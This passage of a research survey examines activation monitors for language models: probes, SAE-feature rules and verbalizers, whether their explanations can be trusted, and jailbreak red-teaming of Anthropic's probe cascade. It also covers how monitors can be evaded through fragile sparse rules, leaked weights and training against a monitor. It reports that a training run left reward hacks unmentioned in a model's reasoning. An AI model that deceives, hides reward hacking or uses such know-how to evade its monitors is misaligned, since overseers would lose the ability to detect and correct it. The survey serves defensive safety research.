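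Many test cases also depend on role-play. In one from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but wrote it as a scene from a novel, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may not be deceiving anyone, just as an actor who says something false on stage isn't deceiving the audience. The same problem affects Apollo's insider trading test, in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

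Instructions can even change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed its belief about itself. If so, a probe that classified its answer as honest would be correct, and any disagreement with a researcher's "lie" label would be due to an error in the label.

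Researchers can avoid some of this by using only cases where the model writes down its intention to deceive. But then they can't tell whether a monitor detects deception or writing about deception, and activation monitors are most needed for models that write less down. Researchers can also train a model to deceive on purpose, but they still have to work out whether it believes what it says and why it says it.

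Even perfect results on a few reliable cases would prove little. If a monitor caught all of ten independent examples of strategic deception, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This bound also holds only if the ten examples resemble the deception that occurs when the monitor is in use.

Legibility matters more when testing can't establish how often a monitor fails, because it lets engineers rule out some of the ways the monitor might fail. An engineer can reject a rule that depends on villains, role-play or disobedience without any labelled examples of strategic deception. Work by Yoo and Skapars suggests that removing such parts of a monitor can improve it in settings for which nobody has labels.

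The same shortage makes a legible monitor hard to verify. Suppose a rule uses a feature described as "concealing one's true purpose", and that description is based on spy novels, role-play and news reports about fraud. The feature may respond to concealment as a topic, as Apollo's probes apparently did, and never fire when a model conceals its own purpose. An engineer would need trustworthy examples of a model doing so to find out, and those are missing. Reading the rule can therefore give much stronger reasons to reject a monitor than to trust it.

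Developers could reduce the problem by building a rule from parts they can test separately. One part might detect what the model believes about a plain matter of fact, another what it has just asserted, and a third whether the conversation is fiction. For the first part, von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times with no incentive to lie and kept only those that the model answered correctly. Developers can collect thousands of examples this way. A rule that combined the three parts might catch many lies, but it would miss a model that misleads people with true statements. It also wouldn't establish whether the model was trying to mislead anyone, and developers would still have no reliable labels for that.

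## Whether explanations of a monitor can be trusted

An engineer who rejects a rule because one of its features is described as "role-play" is relying on that description. If the feature actually responds to something else, the engineer may have discarded a good monitor. Being able to read a monitor helps only if the explanations are true, and the explanation of a single alarm can be right in one respect and wrong in another.

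Suppose a rule over two SAE features flags a conversation, and the reviewer sees the explanation "The model was hiding a threat." That sentence depends on three separate claims:

| Claim | In this example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor computed | Both features fired, so the rule raised an alarm | Run the rule again on the same activations |
| What the features mean | One responds to threats, the other to concealment | See which new texts make each feature fire |
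| What the model was doing | The model was hiding a threat from the user | Change the prompt or the activations and see whether the behaviour changes |

A short logical rule shows exactly what the monitor computed, so anyone can work out when it will fire, but the descriptions of its features may not explain why it works. For example, one of GateWatch's rules identifies spam with 96.8% accuracy, but it requires a feature whose description concerns handling media, and another of its inputs supposedly responds to citations in formal documents. A second rule recognises grammatical sentences with 80% accuracy, but one of its three features is described as concerning financial or scientific results and another as concerning legal terms.

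Spanioli and David took the descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features of language models, and attached them only after finishing the rules. The search for rules therefore did not select for features with accurate descriptions. Even if each description independently had a 90% chance of being accurate, all four descriptions in a four-feature rule would be accurate only 66% of the time.

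### How features get their descriptions

The language model that describes a feature is usually shown only the passages that activate the feature most strongly. *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating descriptions, took these passages from the Pile, a public text collection. Weaker activations can also trigger a GateWatch rule, and they may come from quite different texts.

To score a description, researchers have another language model, the evaluator, use it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains the common tests. In a generation test, the evaluator writes new texts that fit the description, and researchers check whether those texts activate the feature. In a detection test, the evaluator picks out the passages that fit, and researchers score its choices by balanced accuracy. In a fuzzing test, the evaluator judges individual tokens instead of whole passages.

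A description can score well on detection and still mislead people about a rare feature. Suppose it fits 80% of the passages that activate the feature and 10% of those that don't, for a balanced accuracy of 85%. If the feature fires in 1% of ordinary passages, only about 7% of the passages that fit the description will activate the feature. A reviewer who relied on the description would expect far too many alarms. Detection scores tend to favour slightly overbroad descriptions, while generation scores penalise them, so the two are more informative together.

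The scores in *FADE* varied widely, partly because some descriptions were poor and partly because some features are hard to interpret. The tests may also have flaws. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) investigates whether an evaluator could pass them by using the structure of the test items instead of the description. For example, if a tool always placed the activating word in the middle of a passage, an evaluator could use the word's position as a clue.

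Many descriptions don't come with a score. The same study found stored fuzzing results on Neuronpedia for only 12 of the first 1,200 features of one SAE for Gemma-2-2B. But an operator whose rule uses four features needs to check only those four descriptions. An engineer can do this by writing 50 test texts per feature, or 200 in total, which would be impractical for a probe with hundreds of features.

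### Features the model may not use

Even an accurate description of a feature doesn't establish what the model was doing, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the features a probe reads overlap with those that influence behaviour.

They told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. At layer 20, their probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each one aligned with the probe:

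cᵢ = w·dᵢ

Here w is the probe's list of weights, and dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the activation. A second ranking ordered the features by the estimated sensitivity of the model's choice between "True" and "False" to a small change in each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

Next, they removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions from the activations, and counted how many of the model's answers changed.

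| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The probe direction as a whole clearly affects the model's answers, so the probe found something relevant. But the obvious explanation of the probe, a list of the features it weights most heavily, is misleading. Removing those features moved the probe's score more than three times as far as removing the features that rank high in both weight and activity (second row), but changed only half as many answers. A better list takes both weight and activity into account.

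The evidence has limits. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank. Features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, and an equal number high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%. The main experiments also used only one model, one layer and one kind of question.

Removing the influential features made the model more likely to answer "False", whatever the truth was, so it would be wrong to call them "deception features". In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

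Tiwari and colleagues also found that a probe's most important features can depend on an arbitrary choice, the strength of the penalty on large weights. They trained logistic regression probes with increasingly strong penalties. Training accuracy never fell below 98%, but the number of top 30 features that each probe shared with an unpenalized probe fell from about 23 to 18 and then to 4. Two engineers could therefore build almost equally accurate probes and give very different explanations of what the probes detect.

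A monitor can still work despite this. A probe can detect lies using features that merely accompany them, just as a thermometer can detect a fever without measuring its cause. But it would be a mistake to read those features as the model's reasons for lying.

### How much depends on the original run

An October 2026 experiment by Oldfield and colleagues gives some reason for caution about treating an activation monitor's alarm as a record of what happened inside the model at the time, as people often do. The experiment compared original activations with recomputed ones. In the main task, a model judged who was in the wrong in a personal story, and the monitor had to predict whether the user's hint had changed the answer.

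Each monitor was a small set of extra weights applied only after the conversation ended. It could use the model's stored states from the whole conversation and answered "Yes" or "No". To check that this design could detect something absent from the text, the researchers either added a random vector to the model's activations or subtracted it, and the monitors learned to tell which.

| What the prediction used | AUROC across four models |
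|---|---|
| The model's own answer when asked directly | 0.64–0.80 |
| How strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative | 0.92–0.96 |
| Activations from a paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |
| Activations from the same text in a different format | 0.95–0.97 |
| Activations from the original run | 0.96–0.98 |

The models' own reports were by far the least reliable. The trained monitors did much better, but they did almost as well when the model processed a reformatted copy of the conversation. An accurate alarm is weak evidence that the monitor detected the hint influencing the model's answer, because having the model reread the conversation gives much the same information.

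The original activations also helped in a test on one model, where the monitor was given a conversation without a hint and had to predict whether a hint would have changed the answer. No hint had influenced the model yet, so the monitor must have used something else, perhaps signs that the model was unsure. The original run matters most on stories where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. On those stories, the strength of the model's preference, which predicted well overall, had an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the others.

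### Verbalizers that invent details

A verbalizer describes the model in plain sentences, which makes its mistakes easy to believe. In one example from Anthropic, one of the company's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) wrongly described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how common such inventions are by having a language model split each description into claims and compare them with the text that the monitored model had read. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims.

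In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA's description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. The invented names do indicate that the text is about to give somebody's name. The descriptions still contained a lot of correct information, since a language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

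The figure of 76% to 93% probably overstates the problem for a safety reviewer, because it measures how far descriptions go beyond the text, not how often they are wrong about the model. If a model suspected a test that the text never mentioned, a correct description of that suspicion would count as unsupported, and such descriptions are the main reason to use a verbalizer. Invented names can't be defended this way, however, and they give readers reason to doubt an NLA's claims about motives.

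An NLA is trained to write whatever helps a second model rebuild the activation, so training can reward a false detail if it helps the second model do this. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as training continued and the reconstructions improved.

A true detail can also go unrewarded. If activations and guesses all have length 1, the lowest average error that a reconstructor can achieve is

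minimum error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the minimum error is 2. If the description correctly adds that the direction is horizontal, only left and right remain, but their average is still zero and the error is still 2. The verbalizer gains nothing by including this fact.

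Lek and colleagues' remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise using the description. Knowing that the direction is horizontal then helps, because it rules out up and down. On Gemma-3-12B, most claims were still unsupported, but the share fell to 61%, from 78% for an NLA they had trained in the usual way, and the descriptions were about as useful.

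Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalizers reveal anything that a reader couldn't get from the text. They tried two older methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. The better one, which uses the training method from *LatentQA*, averaged 64% on Llama-3.1-8B, the same as an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text and the question. On another model, the text-only copy scored 68% and the verbalizer 61%. Good results on this benchmark therefore don't show that a verbalizer extracts anything from the activations beyond what the text provides.

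Li and colleagues then trained models on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. When the names and facts were entirely fictional, both verbalizers scored zero on every kind of question, even though the monitored model had learned the answers. In another version, the researchers shuffled the facts so that they no longer fitted the stereotypes associated with the names. The verbalizers' answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the monitored model had learned.

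In a reversed version of the experiment, the verbalizer had information about the fictional people and the monitored model did not. The verbalizer trained on *LatentQA* still named the right favourite food 45% of the time. Guessing among at most ten foods may explain part of this, but a verbalizer that faithfully described the monitored model should not have had the answers. A reviewer who reads a description of a model's plan could likewise be reading the verbalizer's own guess about what a model would plan in that situation.

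These experiments used models with about eight billion parameters and methods that predate NLAs. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes a test to separate the two sources of information. An oracle receives activations from identical words that follow different passages. For instance, "He waited by the bank" could follow a story about fishing or one about a robbery. An oracle that relied only on those words would answer the same way both times. Oracles trained with an improved method did significantly better on this test, so at least some oracles use information in the activations that is not in the words themselves.

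An oracle's answer doesn't normally come with a measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate one, using models trained to keep a secret word. Giving the oracle a list of possible words and having it score each one raised accuracy on all four oracles and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method. A reviewer could do the same with possible explanations of an alarm, but the oracle can't choose an explanation that isn't on the list.

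### Whether explanations help a reader

People can also misuse a true explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. Those who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do. But seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

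The experiments are evidence against assuming that people will notice a monitor's mistakes because they can read its rule, although security staff who review alarms every day might do better than people estimating apartment prices. An operator would have to test whether the rule helps its own reviewers, for example by giving it to half of them and comparing how many planted false alarms each group catches.

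In a layered monitoring system, the first reader of an alarm may be another language model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations based on activations help such a reader. The researchers began with odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

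Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or SAE feature descriptions, but none of these helped. On Gemma-3-27B, across several settings, the tools changed Opus's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004. They affected individual predictions, but they misled Opus or omitted the relevant information often enough to cancel the gains. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When a change to the prompt did alter the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

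Results were better in Anthropic's auditing game, where auditors with an NLA found the motivation that researchers had trained into a model in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without one. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the results were better because narrow training can leave a topic in the model's activations that has no connection with the prompt, so anything that seems out of place is a clue. Ordinary behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, so the reader has to work out which part mattered. By this reasoning, a verbalizer may be more useful for finding a hidden goal than for explaining why an agent cheated on one difficult task.

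### Using a doubtful explanation as a lead

Defenders of these tools can argue that explanations, though often wrong, still give an auditor something to check. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on NLAs, examined this argument using the published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause for a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without mentioning the suggested cause, and asked for five possible explanations.

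For the arithmetic problem where Claude ignored a faulty tool, both models' first guess in all ten attempts was that Claude had worked out the answer itself. For the English prompts that Claude answered in Russian, Opus 4.1 had the right cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 in six. The guesses may have been easier because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. But if good guesses are this easy to get, an explanation is useful mainly when it helps an auditor choose between them.

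Experiments can test the explanations of some alarms. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigator changes the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and counts how often the behaviour recurs. A thorough investigation cost about $1.90 in fees, excluding the cost of running the model under investigation. At that price, investigating the roughly 1,090 alarms in the earlier example of a million exchanges would cost about $2,000, and investigating the 50,000 false alarms from the looser threshold would cost about $95,000. The method also needs behaviour that recurs, and the researchers studied only behaviours that appeared in at least 30% of responses. An agent that steals a password once in 10,000 runs would rarely do it again during the investigation.

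False details about a transcript are easy to catch by reading it, but claims about unstated motives are much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. Its NLA descriptions suggested that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Some of those descriptions are probably wrong, but the difference is still informative unless the NLA wrongly reports that Claude recognised a test much more often when it describes coding problems. A reviewer deciding whether to suspend one agent can't average out errors across many descriptions, and has to look for evidence in that agent's transcript and logs.

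## How legible and opaque monitors hold up against adversaries

Most of a monitor's failures are accidents, but some result from users trying to evade it or from training that encourages evasion. Outside users, who can change only the text the model reads, may keep rewording a harmful request until the monitor lets it through. A developer may also train a model in a way that rewards it for not setting off the monitor. This training changes the model itself, along with the activations the monitor depends on, and can teach the model to avoid alarms instead of behaving well.

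### Anthropic's probe and its red-teamers

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it writes a reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two scores:

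final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Here the probe's score gets slightly more than half of the weight in uncertain cases, whereas in Gemini's cascade the language model alone decides them. If the threshold for refusing were 0, a probe score of +4 would outweigh a classifier score of −3.

A probe that reads every layer of a model is opaque. On a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it has about 188,000 weights, none of which corresponds to a named concept. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, an all-layer probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

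The probe has to judge a reply before Claude has finished it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful reply may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those sentences as half suspicious. Anthropic's researchers therefore averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time and gave the averaged score zₜ at each position a weight in the training loss:

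wₜ = e^(zₜ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

Low-scoring positions in a harmful exchange then get almost no weight, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a lot. Probes trained with both changes let through the fewest attacks, and those trained with neither let through the most.

Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on a month of real traffic starting 1 December 2025, so its verdicts did not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. Some of the marked exchanges may be genuine attempts to get weapons information, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

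Anthropic's earlier cascade used two text classifiers. The first processed all traffic, using about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which processed about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, that cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average. With a probe as the first stage and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the average is 0.055 units, about an eighth as much.

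Anthropic tested these systems by offering bounties for universal jailbreaks, strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Participants had eight target questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system that used the probe and found one such vulnerability. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions.

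| System | Relative compute | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't establish that the probe made the system more robust. At the rate for the cascade of two text classifiers, that many attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would turn up one or none about 12% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The comparison is also weaker because the systems guarded different versions of Claude. The stronger result is that Anthropic cut the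 compute to an eighth with no sign of weaker protection.

A bounty programme can also miss vulnerabilities. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same could happen to the newer system.

### Activation monitors against text monitors

The 2024 workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* reported that simple probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and held up better under attack, however much access the attacker had. It also found that the two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors, which is a good reason to combine them. If each of two monitors misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both.

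Later work supports a weaker form of the finding about errors. On Anthropic's recorded attacks, scores from the probe and a text classifier agreed less than scores from two text classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's let through far fewer attacks than either alone, and also worked better than a pair of text classifiers.

The claim about robustness has less support. Whether an activation monitor holds up better than a text monitor seems to depend on the attack. Anthropic's probe beat the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the Haiku one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions, and the people who wrote the attacks it was tested on had not adapted them to the probe. The selected Gemini probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but about twice as many new ones.

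### Secrecy and openness

A readable rule is easier to anticipate if it leaks. Anyone who learns that a monitor raises an alarm only when two named elements appear together knows what it looks for, whereas a person can learn very little from a leaked list of 188,000 numbers. But a computer can still calculate a leaked probe's scores, so the probe isn't safe just because people can't read it. Legibility is also a separate choice from secrecy, since an operator can keep a readable rule secret or publish an opaque probe's weights.

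Security engineers generally hold that a defence should not depend on secrecy, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. The principle favours openness, because outsiders who can study a design can report its weaknesses. It applies imperfectly to monitors, because a cipher has a secret key that its owner can replace after a leak, while a fully published monitor has nothing secret to replace. An operator can create something similar to a key by publishing the method and withholding the trained weights or the threshold. Anthropic's paper does roughly this, giving the design and even the figures 0.55 and 0.45, but not the probe's weights.

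Research on strategic classification, in which people adjust what they submit to get a favourable decision, contains arguments for both sides. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure what publishing an algorithm costs its designer:

price of transparency = designer's cost if published / designer's cost if secret

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure the reverse, using "opacity" to mean secrecy:

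price of opacity = error if secret − error if published

They give conditions under which this price is positive, which makes publishing the better policy. The two papers differ mainly in their assumptions about secrecy. Akyol and colleagues assume that people can respond strategically only to an algorithm they can see, while Ghalme and colleagues assume that people will try to work out a hidden classifier and game it anyway. The second assumption is closer to how attackers treat a monitor.

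Secrecy can also make people's behaviour harder to predict. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people who can't see the current classifier respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the classifier can then raise the worst-case bound on its mistakes by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets how past classifiers are weighted. The factor is 10 when γ = 0.9.

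These results apply better to honest users than to attackers. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) explains that revealing random choices helps when the classifier's designer and users share some interests, while hiding them helps against a pure adversary. A security engineer who knows what triggers a cyberattack monitor might explain a legitimate request more clearly, but someone who wants to build a weapon could use the same knowledge to imitate the engineer. An operator could reasonably tell users what a monitor is for and which kinds of request it blocks, while keeping the exact rule private.

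### Whether a short rule is more fragile

Even a secret rule may be fragile if it depends on only a few features. Suppose a harmful text scores 5 points above a monitor's threshold. If four features each contribute 2.5 points, losing two of them brings the score down to the threshold. If a hundred features each contribute 0.1 points, the same drop requires losing 50.

Researchers who build malware and spam filters have studied this for years. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) measures how evenly a linear classifier spreads its weights over d features:

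E = (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) / (d × largest |wᵢ|)

E, the evenness of a monitor's weights, is 1 if all the weights are equal in size. A monitor that gives equal weight to four SAE features out of 16,384 and ignores the rest has an E of about 0.0002. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) made a detector of Android malware more secure by training it to spread its weights more evenly, so that attackers would have to change more features.

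In the study of linear classifiers, evenly distributed weights worked best when attackers changed a few features a lot, but less even weights held up better when attackers changed many features slightly. Someone who rewords a prompt shifts thousands of activations at once and usually can't choose which, so it isn't clear that the malware result applies to activation monitors.

Sparsity can even improve robustness to attack. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found that classifiers resisted attack better when each feature used only a few of the raw inputs, which limited how much a small change to the input could move the score. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) placed an SAE inside a language model and tested attacks developed on the unmodified model. The attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time when the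 SAE allowed 32 or 64 active features, and 2.3% when it allowed 128 or 256. Both results concern sparse representations in general, and neither involves a rule with only four inputs.

How a rule combines its features also affects how easily an attack can evade it. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of stopping each of two features from firing, independently of the other. A rule that needs both features will miss 36% of these attacks, while a rule that needs only one will miss 4%. Anyone who can read the rule can see which kind it is and add an alternative before an attacker finds the weak point. They would also reject a monitor that relied on final punctuation, as the probe for ChatGPT's writing did, since a user could change the punctuation by accident.

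Developers can also look for fragile rules automatically. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) chooses features for a spam filter by measuring both accuracy and how many words an attacker would have to change to evade the filter, which it counts by simulating attacks. The simulations take extra computing time, but only while the filter is being built. GateWatch selects its rules by accuracy alone, so adding a similar test would be a sensible next step.

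### The comparison that is missing

No published study compares legible and opaque activation monitors of equal accuracy under attack. Spanioli and David tested GateWatch only on fixed sets of texts. GAVEL withstood attackers who padded their conversations, but those attackers were trying to fool a monitor that reads text, and the study compared GAVEL with GPT-4, not with an opaque activation monitor.

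Rozenfeld and colleagues leave attacks on the rules themselves to future work. They expect such attacks to be difficult, because a scam that depends on a threat can hardly succeed without one. This argument is good if the "threat" element detects threats in general, but much weaker if the element mainly detects the kinds of threat in its training data, which GPT-4.1 wrote. An attacker could then make a threat that the element misses.

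A useful experiment would give red-teamers equal time to attack a legible and an opaque monitor with the same miss rate, false positive rate and pooling. Half of the red-teamers would receive the monitor's rule or weights, and the other half would not. Comparing the groups without this information would show whether short rules are more fragile even when attackers haven't seen them. Comparing the groups with it would show how much more damage a leak does when attackers can understand what leaked. Until someone runs such a test, neither side can claim that its kind of monitor is more robust.

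### Training that rewards a quiet monitor

Training a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor's signal, because the training rewards a low score whether or not the behaviour has stopped. A low score after such training therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is under control. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports experiments that trained models against three monitors, one of which was a linear probe. According to the paper, giving two monitors the same weight in the reward doesn't put the model under the same pressure from each, since their scores have different units and reach the model in different ways. This problem affects any comparison of legible and opaque monitors under training.

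Training a model against probes can make them less accurate, but the damage isn't always permanent. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained models to be less toxic using probes in the training objective. One method, which taught the model to prefer some replies over others, unexpectedly preserved the probes' accuracy better than classifier-based methods did. Using a varied set of probes helped little, but training new probes afterwards restored high accuracy, so the information about toxicity was still in the activations. Training new probes requires many labelled examples, so developers could not count on it for detecting strategic deception.

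Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a parallel in written reasoning, which people can also read. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. During the run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

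Someone who judged this run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was improving. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often, although the comparison covers only two runs.

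A model's written reasoning can also become harder to monitor without any such penalty. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) describe experiments at OpenAI on how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over it. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

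Training against a legible activation monitor carries the same risk. If a developer rewards a model for keeping a "deception" feature inactive, the feature may stop activating while the deception continues, and the monitor's rule will look the same as before. An engineer could at least see which feature had stopped activating and test it on known examples. With either kind of monitor, it is safer to keep at least one out of training entirely and to check the model's actions as well as the monitor's scores.

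## What laws, auditors and safety cases ask of a monitor

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States mostly regulate how well safeguards work and what companies must record, publish and report. They do not require safety monitors to have readable rules. Legibility matters more once an alarm leads to a decision about a person, because that person may have a right to an explanation.

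Suppose a company sells access to a language model that ranks job applicants, and uses a probe to flag recruiters who try to make the model discriminate. The law could apply to the ranking model, to the probe as a component, or to the company's decision to suspend a recruiter's account after an alarm. An opaque probe might be acceptable as a component but still leave the company without a good explanation to give the recruiter for the suspension.

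### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for purposes listed in an annex, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because it is powerful. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, has to meet the requirements in Articles 12 to 15.

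| Article | What the provider must do | What this could mean for a probe inside the system |
|---|---|---|
| 12, records | Make the system log events automatically | Log each alarm, with the score, the threshold and the version of the probe |
| 13, transparency | Make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output, and give them instructions that cover its accuracy and limits | State what the score measures and how often alarms are false |
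| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Give reviewers enough information to judge an alarm and the power to dismiss it |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, declare it, and protect the system against errors and attacks | Test the probe on realistic traffic and against people trying to evade it |

Articles 13 and 14 offer the best legal argument for legibility, but they concern the interpretation of outputs. A reviewer who knows from the instructions that eleven of every twelve alarms are false can interpret an alarm sensibly without being able to read the probe's weights. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an example of what can help, but doesn't require any particular one. It also requires providers to make reviewers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.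 A readable rule doesn't necessarily prevent that bias. In one set of experiments, people corrected a model's large mistakes less well when they could see its calculation.

Technical standards were supposed to settle details like these, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems whose purpose is listed in the annex and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. No provider has to comply with Articles 12 to 15 yet.

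### When the monitor is itself a regulated component

A monitor can also come under the Act in its own right, as a "safety component". According to the European Union's amendment, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A probe that stops a chatbot from helping someone make a nerve agent seems to fit that description. But a safety component is high-risk only in certain settings, such as regulated products that need an outside safety assessment or the operation of an electricity grid. If a probe stopped an AI agent from disconnecting part of a grid, its provider might have to apply Articles 12 to 15 to the probe as well as to the agent.

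The EU's most direct standard for monitors comes from a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers any system that could foreseeably produce such images, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The amendment's recitals, which guide how courts interpret the law, suggest measures such as prompt guardrails, content classifiers and abuse detection. A measure is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the images or makes them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around it.

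A classifier's readability doesn't determine whether it meets this standard. Under the recitals, providers should also take corrective measures when people get around the safeguards. A monitor that engineers can diagnose and repair quickly could make this easier, but the provider is free to retrain an opaque one instead.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

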